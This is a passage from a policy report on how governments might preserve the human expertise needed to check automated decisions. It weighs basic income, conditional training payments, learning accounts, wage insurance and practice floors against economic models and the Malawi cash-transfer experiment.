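Altman has also discussed public ownership with Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to own half of the leading AI companies. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman supported the idea but not the 50 percent share. According to the Persian-language article *دنیای بدون شغل؟* (Gooya News, 2026), the Financial Times reported a month later that OpenAI had offered the American government a 5 percent stake worth about $42.6 billion. Divided equally among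 roughly 340 million Americans, the stake would be worth about $125 each, and the yearly return on that would hardly cover the price of a textbook.

Amodei treats basic income as a last resort, for use if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour on a large scale. Anthropic's companion document, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recommends training grants and wage insurance, among other measures, if American unemployment is around 5 percent, and expanded unemployment insurance at around 10 percent. It considers basic income only for unprecedented unemployment.

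That order makes sense for replacing lost wages, but the payments could come much too late to preserve expertise, since skills may fade while unemployment stays low. Some basic income campaigners want payments to start earlier, though their reason is financial security. Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work*, agrees with Kirsten Herrmann of the German group Mein Grundeinkommen that people need a secure income before a labour market crisis.

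Amodei also proposes that anyone facing adverse action by the government should have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's, so that contesting a decision would require no human expertise. This could help the tenant with the housing benefit claim, but the tenant would still be trusting one AI system to check another.

### Objections and replies

A basic income pays people the same whether or not they study, so it doesn't make studying more rewarding than other uses of their time. Van Parijs and Vanderborght reply that people who train can expect to earn more on top of the basic income. That is true as long as employers pay extra for the skill, but automation has reduced or removed that extra pay for the skills this report considers.

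A better reply is to combine the income with free training. Van Parijs told Le Monde that the two are complementary, and Mureithi agrees that a basic income is no substitute for education. Free courses would help people who want to learn a skill and can't afford to, but would do much less for people who see no reason to learn it.

Cost is another objection. Yang's proposal would pay each adult $12,000 a year. If it turned one adult in a thousand into a capable checker, the government would pay out $12 million a year per checker. Van Parijs and Vanderborght answer that such totals are misleading because much of the money returns to the households that paid it in tax. The rest shifts spending between households without using up labour and materials, which building a road would do.

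A basic income has other purposes, such as reducing poverty, so it would be unfair to count its whole cost as spending on expertise. But a government that wanted only more people who can check AI would almost certainly do better to spend the money on training them.

A third problem, according to Reason, is that unconditional cash leads people to work less, and that this is a bad time to encourage it because AI will require many people to find new roles. Van Parijs and Vanderborght would compare a basic income with existing means-tested benefits, which can fall by a euro for every euro earned and so discourage people from taking a job. The effect on work therefore depends partly on what a basic income replaces.

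The effect on expertise also depends on what kind of work people give up. Reason cites the journalist Timothy Lee, who found in 2023 that some translators had responded to AI by specialising in legal and medical texts, which still needed human oversight. If a basic income had led those translators to retire, society would have lost people who practised the relevant skill every day. By contrast, someone who spends the day approving AI output unread gets little practice, so little expertise would be lost if that person worked fewer hours.

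A government could also pay everyone a basic income and pay extra to people who prove they can still find errors. Van Parijs and Vanderborght's theory allows this. They think people's basic entitlements should not depend on what they contribute, but that in joint projects, such as Wikipedia or keeping a city clean, benefits should match contributions. Maintaining a reserve of people who can check AI looks like such a project.

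But the extra payment would bring back some of the administration that supporters of unconditional income want to avoid. In *Philippe Van Parijs replies*, Van Parijs considers a "participation income", which would go to anyone doing socially useful activity, paid or unpaid. He thinks the condition would make a basic income easier to pass, but shares the political philosopher Brian Barry's fear of "an enormous bureaucracy entrusted with arbitrary monitoring powers". A test of error detection would be narrower than a judgement about what is socially useful, but officials would still have to decide which errors count.

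## The case for tying payments to learning

A basic income can help people afford a course, but it pays the same amount to people who never study. Supporters of conditional payments want the money to depend on learning. A government could pay cash to people who prove they have learned something, or fund accounts that pay only for training.

### What a condition adds to the money

Economists distinguish between the income effect and the price effect of a payment. The income effect is that people with more money buy more of many things they value, perhaps including education. The price effect is that people choose more of something when it gets cheaper compared with the alternatives. Unconditional cash has only an income effect on learning, while cash for finishing a course has both effects because it makes the learner richer and lowers the price of the course.

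A hypothetical example shows why the price of learning matters. Suppose a course in checking benefit decisions costs 6,000, including fees and the value of the learner's time, and raises lifetime pay by 4,000. Someone who cares only about money would lose 2,000 by taking it. An unconditional gift of 3,000 doesn't change that, because they would end up 3,000 ahead without the course and only 1,000 ahead with it. If the 3,000 is paid only on completion, they would end up 1,000 ahead with the course and gain nothing without it. Any completion payment above 2,000 would make the course worth taking.

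Costs and motives vary, so no payment would persuade everyone to take a course. Suppose 20 out of 100 people would take it without a payment, 35 would take it if they were paid 3,000 for completing it, and 24 would take it if all 100 received 3,000 unconditionally. The unconditional payment adds four people who wanted to take the course but couldn't afford the fees.

| | 3,000 on completion | 3,000 to everyone |
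|---|---|---|
| People who study | 35 | 24 |
| Extra learners | 15 | 4 |
| Total spending | 105,000 | 300,000 |
| Spending on people who would have studied anyway | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Spending on people who never study | 0 | 228,000 |
| Spending per extra learner | 7,000 | 75,000 |

Deadweight is public money spent on training that people would have taken anyway. It makes up 57 percent of the completion payments in this example. Of the 7,000 spent per extra learner, 3,000 goes to that learner and 4,000 to people who would have studied without the payment. If only 5 people would have studied anyway and the payment still attracted 15 more, the spending per extra learner would fall to 4,000. Completion payments therefore give the best value for skills that few people would learn without them, although people may also need a larger payment to learn such skills if the skills no longer raise wages.

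The universal payment does very poorly by this measure, but the 76 recipients who never study still get 3,000 each, which they can use for rent or to live on while they leave a bad job. If the government thinks this security alone justifies 91 percent of the spending, the remaining 9 percent comes to roughly 7,000 per extra learner, about the same as the completion payment. A government that wants a basic income for other reasons therefore gets the four extra learners at little further cost. A government that wants only learners would need the universal payment to attract about 43 extra learners, instead of 4, to match the completion payment.

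The example also assumes that the course works. If a third of the extra learners can find errors afterwards, the completion payment costs 21,000 per extra checker. That share could well be lower among people who came for the money than among those who would have come anyway. The numbers of learners are assumptions too, and only trials can show how people respond.

### Money that buys only training

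A learning account works much like cash for someone who already spends heavily on approved courses, because it frees the same amount of their own money for other things. For everyone else, it makes approved courses free up to a limit. The money also comes at the start, so learners without savings don't have to pay the fees themselves and then wait for a reward.

But an account doesn't pay for the learner's time. Suppose the invented course's 6,000 cost is made up of 4,500 in fees and 1,500 in time. An account holding 3,000 cuts the learner's cost to 3,000, which is less than the 4,000 gain in pay, so the course becomes worth taking. If instead the fees are 1,500 and the time is worth 4,500, the account can cover only the fees, and the learner still gives up 4,500 to gain 4,000. Keeping up a skill by hand takes mostly time, so an account alone is poorly suited to supporting it.

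The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 16 June 2022 on individual learning accounts* (2022) names lack of time as an important barrier to training and recommends paid training leave, or a replacement income, alongside the accounts. Most member states already had some form of training leave by March 2022, but awareness and use were often low, and it often left out people in irregular work.

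### Reasons to attach a condition

A government that attaches conditions to a payment needs a reason not to let recipients decide for themselves. Economists usually give one of three reasons: learning also benefits people other than the recipient, recipients misjudge what is good for them, or voters will support the payments only if recipients do something in return.

For oversight skills, the best reason to tie payments to learning is that the learning benefits other people. In the invented example, the learner counts only the 4,000 in extra pay. If each new checker also saves neighbours 5,000 in benefits that an AI system would have wrongly stopped, the course is worth 9,000 to society and costs 6,000, but the learner still turns it down. A payment of a little over 2,000 for taking the course would make it worthwhile for the learner, and the government can justify it without assuming that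 the learner is foolish or lazy.

This argument supports paying a limited number of people to learn, not making everybody's income depend on studying, because the tenth person in a town who can understand a benefits letter adds much less than the first. The argument is also weaker when an employer benefits most. A hospital already has some reason to pay for its radiologists' training, so a public payment may replace money the hospital would have spent.

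A common argument for supporting adult training is that people lack information. The Council of the European Union writes that many adults may not know which skills they need, what support exists or whether the courses are good. Similarly, a trainee who lets AI do the exercises might not notice how little they are learning. But a translator who lets an unpaid skill lapse may fully understand the situation. And if people do lack information, career guidance might be enough, without conditions on their payments.

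A reserve of people who can check automated systems needs political support, because it must be funded even in years when the systems work well and the spending looks wasteful. Voters may accept the spending more readily if recipients have to do something in return. But the conditions voters like, such as proof of job search, may have nothing to do with finding errors. If the payments are meant to protect other people from those errors, they should depend on recipients' skill at finding them.

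### What current proposals would pay for

Most current proposals would help people move into jobs that employers want to fill. The European recommendation is the most detailed on learning accounts. It asks member states to consider an account for every working-age adult, employed or not, with funding for, as an example, 30 hours of training a year, or 50 hours for those most in need. People could save up for longer courses, within limits set by each country. Each government would keep a public register of eligible courses and regularly review the criteria for inclusion. The European Commission is due to report on progress by June 2027.

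Someone who saved 30 hours a year for five years could take a 150-hour course, which is enough to learn a good deal about auditing benefit decisions, though the course would still have to count as relevant to the labour market. Holders may also spend the money on having their skills assessed, so an account could pay for a test of unaided error detection. Governments may top up accounts in strategic sectors, and the recommendation does not rule out treating the checking of AI systems as one.

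Anthropic (2026) proposes a wider range of measures for the United States in its *Economic Policy Framework*. Americans would get capital accounts that grow over time, to draw on for retraining, relocation or credentials. Training grants would go to programmes that have links to employers and place people in roles "with strong current demand". If unemployment reached about 10 percent, monthly relief payments would go to people who had used up their unemployment insurance and to new entrants to the labour market who could document an unsuccessful job search. Those who took jobs in shortage fields, such as elder care or infrastructure, would get more.

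None of these payments is likely to preserve a skill that employers no longer pay for. A grant tied to current demand is more likely to retrain a redundant radiologist as a care worker than to keep them reading scans. That may be right for the radiologist and for people who need care, but a government that also wanted a reserve of people who could check the automated work would have to pay for it separately. Anthropic reports that the evidence on traditional government retraining is mixed. It also reports that shorter programmes linked to particular employers have raised participants' incomes considerably, though higher incomes don't measure skill at catching errors.

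Insurance proposals attach the money to a new job. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* sets out a costed scheme to protect workers from disruption by AI. Litan's earlier design, in Brookings' *Wage insurance* (2016), would pay displaced workers once they found a new job, but only until two years after they lost the old one. Someone who found work after six months would get eighteen months of payments. The deadline gives people a reason to search hard and, if necessary, to accept lower pay for a while in return for learning new skills on the job. Litan argued that people learn best on the job rather than through government courses, unless they are making a major change of career.

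Wage insurance is in this sense a conditional payment for learning, though the condition is employment and nobody checks what the worker learns. A range of American organisations support it. Third Way, a centrist think tank, wants a federal scheme because retraining alone may not restore the incomes of mid-career and older workers. Anthropic also recommends it, citing American evidence that it gets more people into work, along with less encouraging studies from Canada and Germany. Whether it preserves expertise depends a lot on which jobs people take. The insurance treats a translator who takes a lower-paid job checking machine translations of contracts the same as one who becomes a driver, though the first keeps using the skill and the second probably loses it.

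Other proposals would give people more time between jobs. Under the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats introduced in October 2026, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, compared with up to 26 weeks now (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). A year is long enough for a serious course, but unemployment insurance replaces only part of a worker's wages (Equitable Growth, *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*), so recipients might struggle to pay the fees. The extension would also come too late to preserve many skills. The same think tank's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for delay. This argument is even stronger for skills that take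 years to rebuild.

*Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes changing the mix of support according to how severe unemployment becomes. If AI causes only a temporary rise in unemployment, the paper favors insuring workers' incomes and helping them into new jobs. If joblessness becomes widespread and lasting, it shifts the emphasis to an income guarantee. This makes sense when the purpose of training is employment, since there is little point in requiring people to prepare for jobs that don't exist. But widespread joblessness strengthens the case for paying people to check AI systems, because the fewer people who use a skill at work, the more a society may need to pay somebody to keep it.

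### Participation income as a middle course

The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a participation income in the 1990s as a compromise between a basic income and conditional benefits. People would qualify by doing paid work, taking part in approved education or training, caring for children or elderly relatives, looking for a job or doing recognised voluntary work. People who could not contribute because of illness, disability or old age would still qualify.

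Atkinson's condition is much easier to meet than passing a course, so it does less to encourage learning. A claims clerk with a job already qualifies, so taking a course in error detection earns the clerk nothing extra. Someone unemployed and looking for work also qualifies. The payment encourages study only among people who would not otherwise qualify, and even they could volunteer instead.

Volunteering could be useful in itself, though. A former benefits clerk could qualify for payments by spending a few hours a week at an advice centre, reading decision letters and helping people appeal. Unlike a course, this would let the clerk practise on real cases and would help neighbours straight away. But it would be difficult to decide which activities count, and Brian Barry feared that this task would require an enormous bureaucracy.

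Henning Meyer goes further in Social Europe's *No Need For Basic Income* (2017) and proposes that governments guarantee paid activity, with retraining at its core. Meyer worries that people who live on a basic income for years will lose the ability to work. Under a job guarantee, the government could pay for socially useful activities regardless of their market value. The scheme would be closer to public employment than to a transfer. Meyer's examples are health, care, sport and local culture. Auditing automated decisions would fit the same reasoning, but somebody would have to supply enough real decisions to audit.

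### People who cannot meet the condition

Conditions tend to exclude the people who find them hardest to meet. A parent without childcare may be unable to attend a course, and a completion payment is little use to someone who can't pay the fees in advance. Paperwork excludes others. The United States set up Trade Adjustment Assistance more than 60 years ago to help workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) finds that the program failed to reach many of them.

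In *If Robots Come for Our Jobs*, Ramzanali prefers retraining and income insurance to a basic income, but would drop the requirement that workers prove why their jobs disappeared. Anyone out of work could then get the longer support once reserved for people who lost their jobs to trade. Ramzanali concedes that research on retraining low-skilled adults is "mixed at best" and wants governments to experiment with teaching methods and course lengths before the retraining is needed.

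How much it matters that a learning condition excludes some people depends on who is supposed to check the AI systems. A hospital choosing a few overseers can pick people with the time and talent to pass a demanding test, and it loses little if others drop out. Exclusion matters more when people need help contesting decisions about their own lives. People who depend on housing benefit are more likely to have an AI system decide their claims, and they may well turn first to friends and neighbours for help. If the condition suits only people with savings and free evenings, most of the new checkers will live outside these claimants' neighbourhoods.

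Choice among courses would help some people. The Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* argues that narrow, inflexible training pathways waste money, and that workers should choose from a range of options with good information about each. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that unions run both unemployment benefits and retraining. A union of claims clerks probably knows better than a ministry which errors the software makes, and it could support a member who reported one. But it would also want its members' payments to continue, so it shouldn't be the only judge of whether they had kept their skills.

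### Paying for attendance or for skill

Governments usually verify what they can easily count. The example in the European recommendation measures training in hours, and many schemes pay when a provider confirms that someone attended or finished. A provider that earns money for every completed course has little reason to fail anyone. Even accurate attendance records may show little about skill. In Morocco, for example, children went to school more but did not clearly do better in mathematics.

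Paying people for passing a test would be closer to the purpose of preserving expertise. The test would have to mix faulty decisions with sound ones and penalise candidates for rejecting sound ones. Candidates would work without AI, on new cases each time, and retake the test every year or two, so that the payment rewards keeping a skill as well as acquiring it. A payment to an expert who passes without studying isn't necessarily deadweight, since the expert may have stayed in practice to earn it. The clearest deadweight would be payments to people who still do the work by hand every day.

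Setting such tests would cost money, but roughly 24 percent of American workers hold a professional certificate or licence, according to Anthropic, so many fields already have bodies that examine people. Anthropic also cites evidence that licensing rules reduce employment and raise prices without making people better off overall. A payment for passing a test would avoid these problems, because people who failed or never took the test could still do the job.

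However, a stricter test increases the risk for the learner. Someone who gives up 4,500 worth of time and then fails gets nothing, and people with little money can least afford that risk. A government could reduce it by paying the fees through an account and adding cash for those who pass. The learner would still bear the cost of the time unless the government also paid for study leave.

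## The case for practice at work instead of transfers

An annual test can show whether someone has kept a skill, but the person still needs somewhere to practise. Most experts learned on the job from people who were better at it, and they stay good because they keep doing the work. If a hospital leaves every scan to software, its radiologists will get out of practice whatever the government pays them, and a trainee with a basic income will still have no scans to read. People who favour practice at work therefore want governments to regulate, tax or subsidise employers instead of giving money to households.

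One might expect employers to do this unprompted, since they need skilled staff. Three recent economic models give different reasons why they may not.

### Novices who learn from weaker experts

Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning they can't fully write it down, and trainees pick it up by working beside them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy where skill is passed on only this way. People spend half their working lives as novices and half as experts. Each expert who produces anything needs several novices for the routine tasks that machines can't do, and each novice ends up exactly as skilled as their mentor. Because the best experts train several novices each, their methods spread and output grows.

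If machines become able to do more of the routine tasks, the best experts hire fewer novices. The other novices still find work, but with less skilled experts who previously couldn't make a profit by hiring anyone. The number of junior jobs stays the same, but more novices learn from weaker mentors and later become weaker mentors themselves. With the values Ide chose for illustration, the new machines raise output by 68 percent immediately but cut its growth from about 30 percent a period to about 10 percent, where a period is half a working life. After three periods, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines.

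In the model, novices would pay to keep their places with the best experts, but they have no savings, and they can't borrow because a lender could neither inspect their skill nor seize it. They can pay only by working for less, and the best experts already pay them nothing. (Ide takes this zero wage to include jobs with low pay for very long hours, such as medical residencies.) So when the experts decide to automate, they don't account for the full value of the lost places to the novices.

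Transfers could help under this assumption. Ide doesn't discuss giving novices cash, but a novice with money could pay a leading expert for a place, as families once paid craftsmen to take on apprentices. A basic income that only let novices work unpaid would not be enough, because the best experts' novices already do that.

The result also depends on experts being unable to take on more projects. If machines need much less supervision than novices, an expert might run more projects at once and train more people in total. Ide shows that automation could then spread skill faster. Automating tasks from which novices learn nothing also does no harm.

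Some evidence suggests that it matters whom people learn from. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues in which younger engineers at a large American company received more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. In another study, economists who entered a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions, with lasting effects on their research. Neither study was about automation, and Ide acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that technology moves novices to weaker mentors.

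### Young workers' jobs

Employment records can at least show whether beginners are entering an occupation. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll data on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and divides occupations into fifths by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore employ 19 percent fewer young people than they would if they had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

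Employers mostly reduced hiring and did not dismiss more young people. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and held steady or rose where they use it more to assist their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). That explanation looks weaker now, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when Brynjolfsson's team controls for how sensitive occupations are to rates. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, points to other studies that found less hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

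The Canadian evidence is less clear. In a Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. They could not separate AI's effects from those of the pandemic, population change and trade tensions with the United States. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting into highly exposed occupations, while workers left or lost such jobs about as often as other jobs. But it dates the change from 2019, before ChatGPT existed. CSLS's *The Weakest Link*, a report on young Canadians' worsening job prospects, attributes part of the problem to a slowing economy.

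The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because few firms have adopted AI.

It seems likely, then, that fewer young Americans are entering the exposed occupations, though it is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. Even if interest rates are partly responsible, the decline matters for expertise, because people who aren't hired can't learn on the job. The records also don't show who trains the young people who are hired. If Ide is right, expertise could decline even if the number of junior jobs held steady.

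### Staff as a fallback

AI sometimes fails, which gives firms their own reason to keep people in practice. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model a firm whose AI, when it functions, does better than the worker. The firm chooses how much of the work to route through the worker. Involving the worker more lowers output today but builds or preserves skill the firm may need later.

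To stop the worker's skill from declining, the firm must route at least this share of the work through them:

*minimum share* = *g* / (*f* × *p* + *g*)

Here *p* is the chance that the AI fails, *g* is the rate at which skill erodes when the AI does the work, and *f* is the rate at which an involved worker learns. With Singh and colleagues' illustrative values (*g* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.5), the share is 57 percent when the AI fails 45 percent of the time. It rises to 92 percent when the AI fails only 5 percent of the time, because the worker gets less practice from handling failures. But the firm then needs its fallback less often, so it has less reason to pay for it.

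If workers can't leave, the firm gives the most practice to its least skilled staff, because they have the most to learn and their wages are lower. It trains them only to the level it needs for emergencies, and it lets workers above that level decline towards it.

If workers can move between firms, a job that builds skill also attracts recruits. Firms can then shift practice to the more skilled workers just below the AI's level, because improvement raises these workers' market wage the most and letting them practice reduces output the least. But a firm loses some of the benefit when workers take their skill elsewhere. If workers care little about what they learn on the job, firms invest less in skill than they would if nobody could leave.

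This argument assumes that learning is strongest when the AI works most of the time but sometimes fails, and that firms pay standard wages, so they can't outbid each other. (Singh and colleagues also ran simulations in which firms could offer bonuses, with similar results.) The most important assumption for preserving expertise is that the market keeps paying more for unaided skill. If it stops, workers have no financial reason to choose the job with more practice, and competition for staff no longer protects the skill. A firm would still want a fallback for when the AI fails, but only one as good as its own losses justify.

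A basic income could help indirectly in this model. If financial security let people give more weight to learning when they choose a job, as Van Parijs and Vanderborght hope, firms would have to offer more practice to attract them.

### Why a basic income may not slow automation

People need tasks to practise on, so it matters how much work firms automate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competing firms automate more than is good even for the firms themselves, because workers who lose their jobs buy less.

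Suppose a worker costs 100 per task and AI costs 30, so automating the task saves 70. The displaced worker recovers 30 percent of the lost income from a new job or benefits, leaving a net loss of 70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 in sales. If it has seven equal firms, the one that automates bears 5 of this loss and the other six bear 30. Each further task is harder to automate than the last. With the illustrative values in the paper, every firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, though each would make more profit if they all stopped at 35 percent.

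A basic income raises every firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it automates. It does not change the saving or the lost sales per task, so each firm still automates 65 percent of its tasks. A tax of 30 per automated task, equal to the loss the firm imposes on its competitors, would reduce this to 35 percent.

Retraining, or payments aimed at displaced workers, would narrow the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be most profitable for them jointly, but it wouldn't help preserve human skill. Suppose wage insurance raised the share of income that displaced workers recover from 30 to 60 percent. Under the same formulas, firms would automate slightly more, about 67 percent of tasks, because each lay-off would lose them fewer sales. The gap would narrow because the most profitable joint level would rise further, to 50 percent.

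The result holds only if several firms compete, displaced workers don't regain their full income, and the basic income goes equally to people with and without jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against reading it as a verdict on every UBI design. Wages are fixed in the basic model. If a basic income led workers to hold out for higher pay, automating would save more per task, and firms would probably automate more.

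The model also leaves out learning. It counts a task that stays with a person the same whether the task teaches them to find errors or only to click "approve". The model therefore gives a reason to doubt that a basic income would keep people doing the work, but it doesn't support the claim that a general tax on automation would preserve the right skills. Ide suggests the narrower measure of taxing or limiting certain uses of tools that automate entry-level work, where there is evidence that those uses weaken training.

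### Practice floors

A practice floor preserves skill more directly than a transfer does. It requires people to perform a task a minimum number of times in a given period to stay qualified. Gan and Gan describe two American examples. A licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming duties. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

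These minimums certify recent experience, which isn't the same as skill. The nuclear regulator fills some of the gap by also requiring operators to pass an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. Ordinary shifts would be poor preparation for these events because a well-run reactor should almost never produce them.

The landing rule covers a narrower part of the job. Three landings don't show how much a pilot flies by hand between takeoff and landing, or whether the pilot could diagnose a failure. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in normal operations and training. In 2016 government auditors found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots kept up their manual flying, and had limited ability to find out how often they flew by hand.

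A simple count would be even less informative for people who check AI decisions. Suppose one benefit decision in 200 is wrong and a clerk has to check 60 decisions a quarter without AI. The clerk would meet an error about once every ten months and could satisfy the rule by approving everything. The agency would need to plant errors among the cases and record how many the clerk catches. It would also need to know how quickly the skill fades, so it could set the minimum high enough for the skill to last until new staff are ready.

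### What floors cost and whom they miss

The better the automation, the more output an employer gives up by having people work by hand. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of requiring an organisation to stay able to catch at least half of all errors during any interruption. The rule adds no cost with the two weaker checkers in their illustration, because the organisation would keep that much skill anyway, but it raises total costs by about 15 percent with the strongest checker.

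Patients or customers may also be worse off. If a doctor practises by examining a patient without an AI that would have spotted more, the patient gets a worse examination. The doctor can avoid this by committing to a judgement before seeing the AI's. The patient then benefits from both, and the main drawback is the extra time it takes the doctor. Singh and colleagues list this among the methods that institutions use, along with AI-free settings and a minimum number of unaided cases before a trainee gets access to AI. The oil company Shell, for example, requires early-career staff to frame a problem themselves before they use AI.

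A floor also limits how many people can stay qualified. If a hospital sets aside 600 scans a quarter for unaided reading and each radiologist must read 100, it can keep six radiologists in practice. Trainees who need the same scans would displace some of those radiologists. Practice floors are therefore better at maintaining the skills of a small group of experts than at bringing in beginners, and a government worried about entry-level jobs would also need another policy.

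Someone also has to enforce the rule. A regulator can suspend a pilot's licence, but most translators, programmers and claims clerks don't need a licence to work. A government could make employers responsible for practice instead. In Europe, regulators might eventually treat regular practice as part of the competence that the AI Act requires of overseers.

Practice at work doesn't help people who challenge decisions from outside. A retired benefits clerk who reads neighbours' letters has no employer to schedule practice and no licence that requires it. If practice takes place only at work, most of the people who can still spot a bad decision will work for the organisations that make the decisions, and a tenant looking for an independent expert may not find one.

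### Simulation as a substitute

Simulated practice could reach these outsiders. A benefits agency could take old decisions whose correct outcomes it knows, remove the names and plant extra errors. A clerk could see more errors in an afternoon than in a year of ordinary work, and the retired clerk could do the same exercises at home. If such exercises preserved skill as well as real cases do, expertise would depend much less on employers, and a learning account or conditional payment could support it.

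Simulation has worked well for some medical skills, but the designer of an exercise has to choose which clues and mistakes to include, and can easily leave out tacit knowledge. Exercises based on old cases would also omit new kinds of error that a later AI system might make. These omissions matter less for keeping an experienced clerk in practice than for training someone who has never handled a claim.

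Ide raises the possibility that AI could help novices acquire tacit knowledge by showing them many examples and guiding them on demand. If it can, working beside a leading expert will matter less, and the case for relying on employers will weaken. But the experiments in which AI helped people during practice and left them worse at working alone are a reason for caution.

### Transfers that pay for practice

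Some transfers could pay for practice directly. Ide suggests subsidies for junior jobs with good mentors, and public support for apprenticeships or for training modelled on medical residencies. Such a subsidy is close to a conditional transfer whose condition is supervised work. Singapore already has a scheme that places people in jobs and trains them there.

If Ide's model is right, the problem is the quality of mentors rather than the number of junior jobs, so a flat payment for every junior job would be poorly targeted. Firms with weak mentors could collect the money as easily as firms with excellent ones. A government could instead pay more to employers whose former trainees do well on tests taken without AI, although this would also reward firms for picking the most able applicants.

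For outsiders, a government could combine regular practice with testing, as the nuclear rule does. It might pay the retired clerk to review 60 benefit decisions a quarter without AI, provided the clerk also passes an annual test with planted errors. Unlike a payment for completing a course, this would pay for the time it takes to maintain a skill. The agency would have to keep supplying its own decisions, including recent ones, to people whose task is to find its mistakes. It would have a reason to choose easy cases, so someone independent should select them.

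## Whether conditions raise learning or only school attendance

Requiring a retired clerk to review benefit decisions in return for payment makes sense only if the requirement changes what the clerk does. Someone who would practise anyway, or who would refuse at any price, behaves the same whether or not the money has conditions. In the closest experiments, economists in poor countries gave some families cash only if a child attended school and gave others the cash regardless.

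### Conditional and unconditional cash in Malawi

In *Cash or Condition?*, Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2011) describe what they believe was the first experiment to compare conditional and unconditional payments with no payment. It covered 2,284 girls and young women aged 13 to 22 in Zomba, a poor district of southern Malawi, who were all unmarried and in school when it began. The researchers drew lots to decide what each local area would get. In 2008 and 2009 they offered conditional payments to 506 participants, unconditional payments to 283 and nothing to the other 1,495.

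Parents got $4 to $10 a month and girls got $1 to $5, for ten months of the year. The total averaged $10 a month, nearly a tenth of a typical household's consumption. A girl in the conditional group who attended less than 80 percent of school days in one month lost the next month's payment, but she could earn payments again by returning to school. The programme also paid secondary-school fees for the conditional group and gave unconditional families an equivalent sum in cash. Girls in the unconditional group only had to collect the money in person.

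| Effect by the end of the payments, compared with no payment | Conditional cash | Unconditional cash |
|---|---|---|
| School terms enrolled out of six, by the girls' own account | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Fall in dropout, by their teachers' account | Larger | 43% as large |
| Attendance in 2009 among enrolled girls | +8 percentage points | No clear change |
| English reading score | +0.14 standard deviations | No clear change |
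| Ever married (18% without payments) | No clear change | −7.9 percentage points |
| Ever pregnant (about 25% without payments) | No clear change | −6.7 percentage points |

The girls' own reports indicated that unconditional cash did more than conditional cash to keep them in school. Their teachers' reports indicated the opposite, and the attendance registers support the teachers. Among girls who got no payments and said they had been enrolled in one particular term, 17 percent had not attended at all. Girls in the unconditional group exaggerated just as much, while those in the conditional group, whose attendance the programme checked every month, exaggerated less than half as much. A government that relied on people's own reports of whether they had trained could easily choose the wrong design for its training payments.

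Baird and colleagues also tested the girls at home in English, mathematics and general reasoning, and nobody's payment depended on the result. The conditional group did better than the unpaid girls in all three tests, while the unconditional group showed no clear gain in any. The gain in English would move a girl from the middle of the unpaid group to ahead of about 56 percent of it, a modest return on two years of payments. The two paid groups differed significantly only in English, and only by a lenient standard of significance.

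A rough calculation suggests that the condition helped girls who would have stayed in school anyway. By early 2010, dropout was about 6 percentage points lower in the conditional group than among unpaid girls. If the whole gain in English had come from the girls who would otherwise have dropped out, each of them would have had to improve by more than two standard deviations, which is implausible. Better attendance probably explains some of the remaining gain, since enrolled girls in the conditional group went to school for at least ten more days in 2009. The attendance figure is less certain than the others because the researchers found legible registers for fewer than half of the girls whose records they looked for.

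The conditional group's advantage in English over the unconditional group disappeared among girls who were 16 or over at the start. Conditional transfers totalling $5 a month raised enrolment as much as larger conditional transfers did. Without a condition, the programme would have had to pay parents more than $10 to achieve the same enrolment.

### What the condition cost the girls who dropped out

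Unconditional cash did far more than conditional cash to delay marriage and pregnancy. To explain why, Baird and colleagues estimate that about 61 percent of girls would be in school with unconditional cash, including many who would be there with no cash at all. Another 8 percent would stay only if the payment depended on attendance. The remaining 31 percent would drop out either way, and under the conditional scheme they would lose the money when they were most likely to marry. About half of the girls who had left school in the conditional group were married by early 2010, about twice the share among those who had left school in the unconditional group.

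On these estimates, the condition kept 8 of every 100 girls in school and withheld money from 31. The programme paid out 19 percent less per girl in the conditional group, and Baird and colleagues think this saving would more than cover the cost of checking attendance in most programmes. But the saving came from girls who missed or left school, including those who most needed the income.

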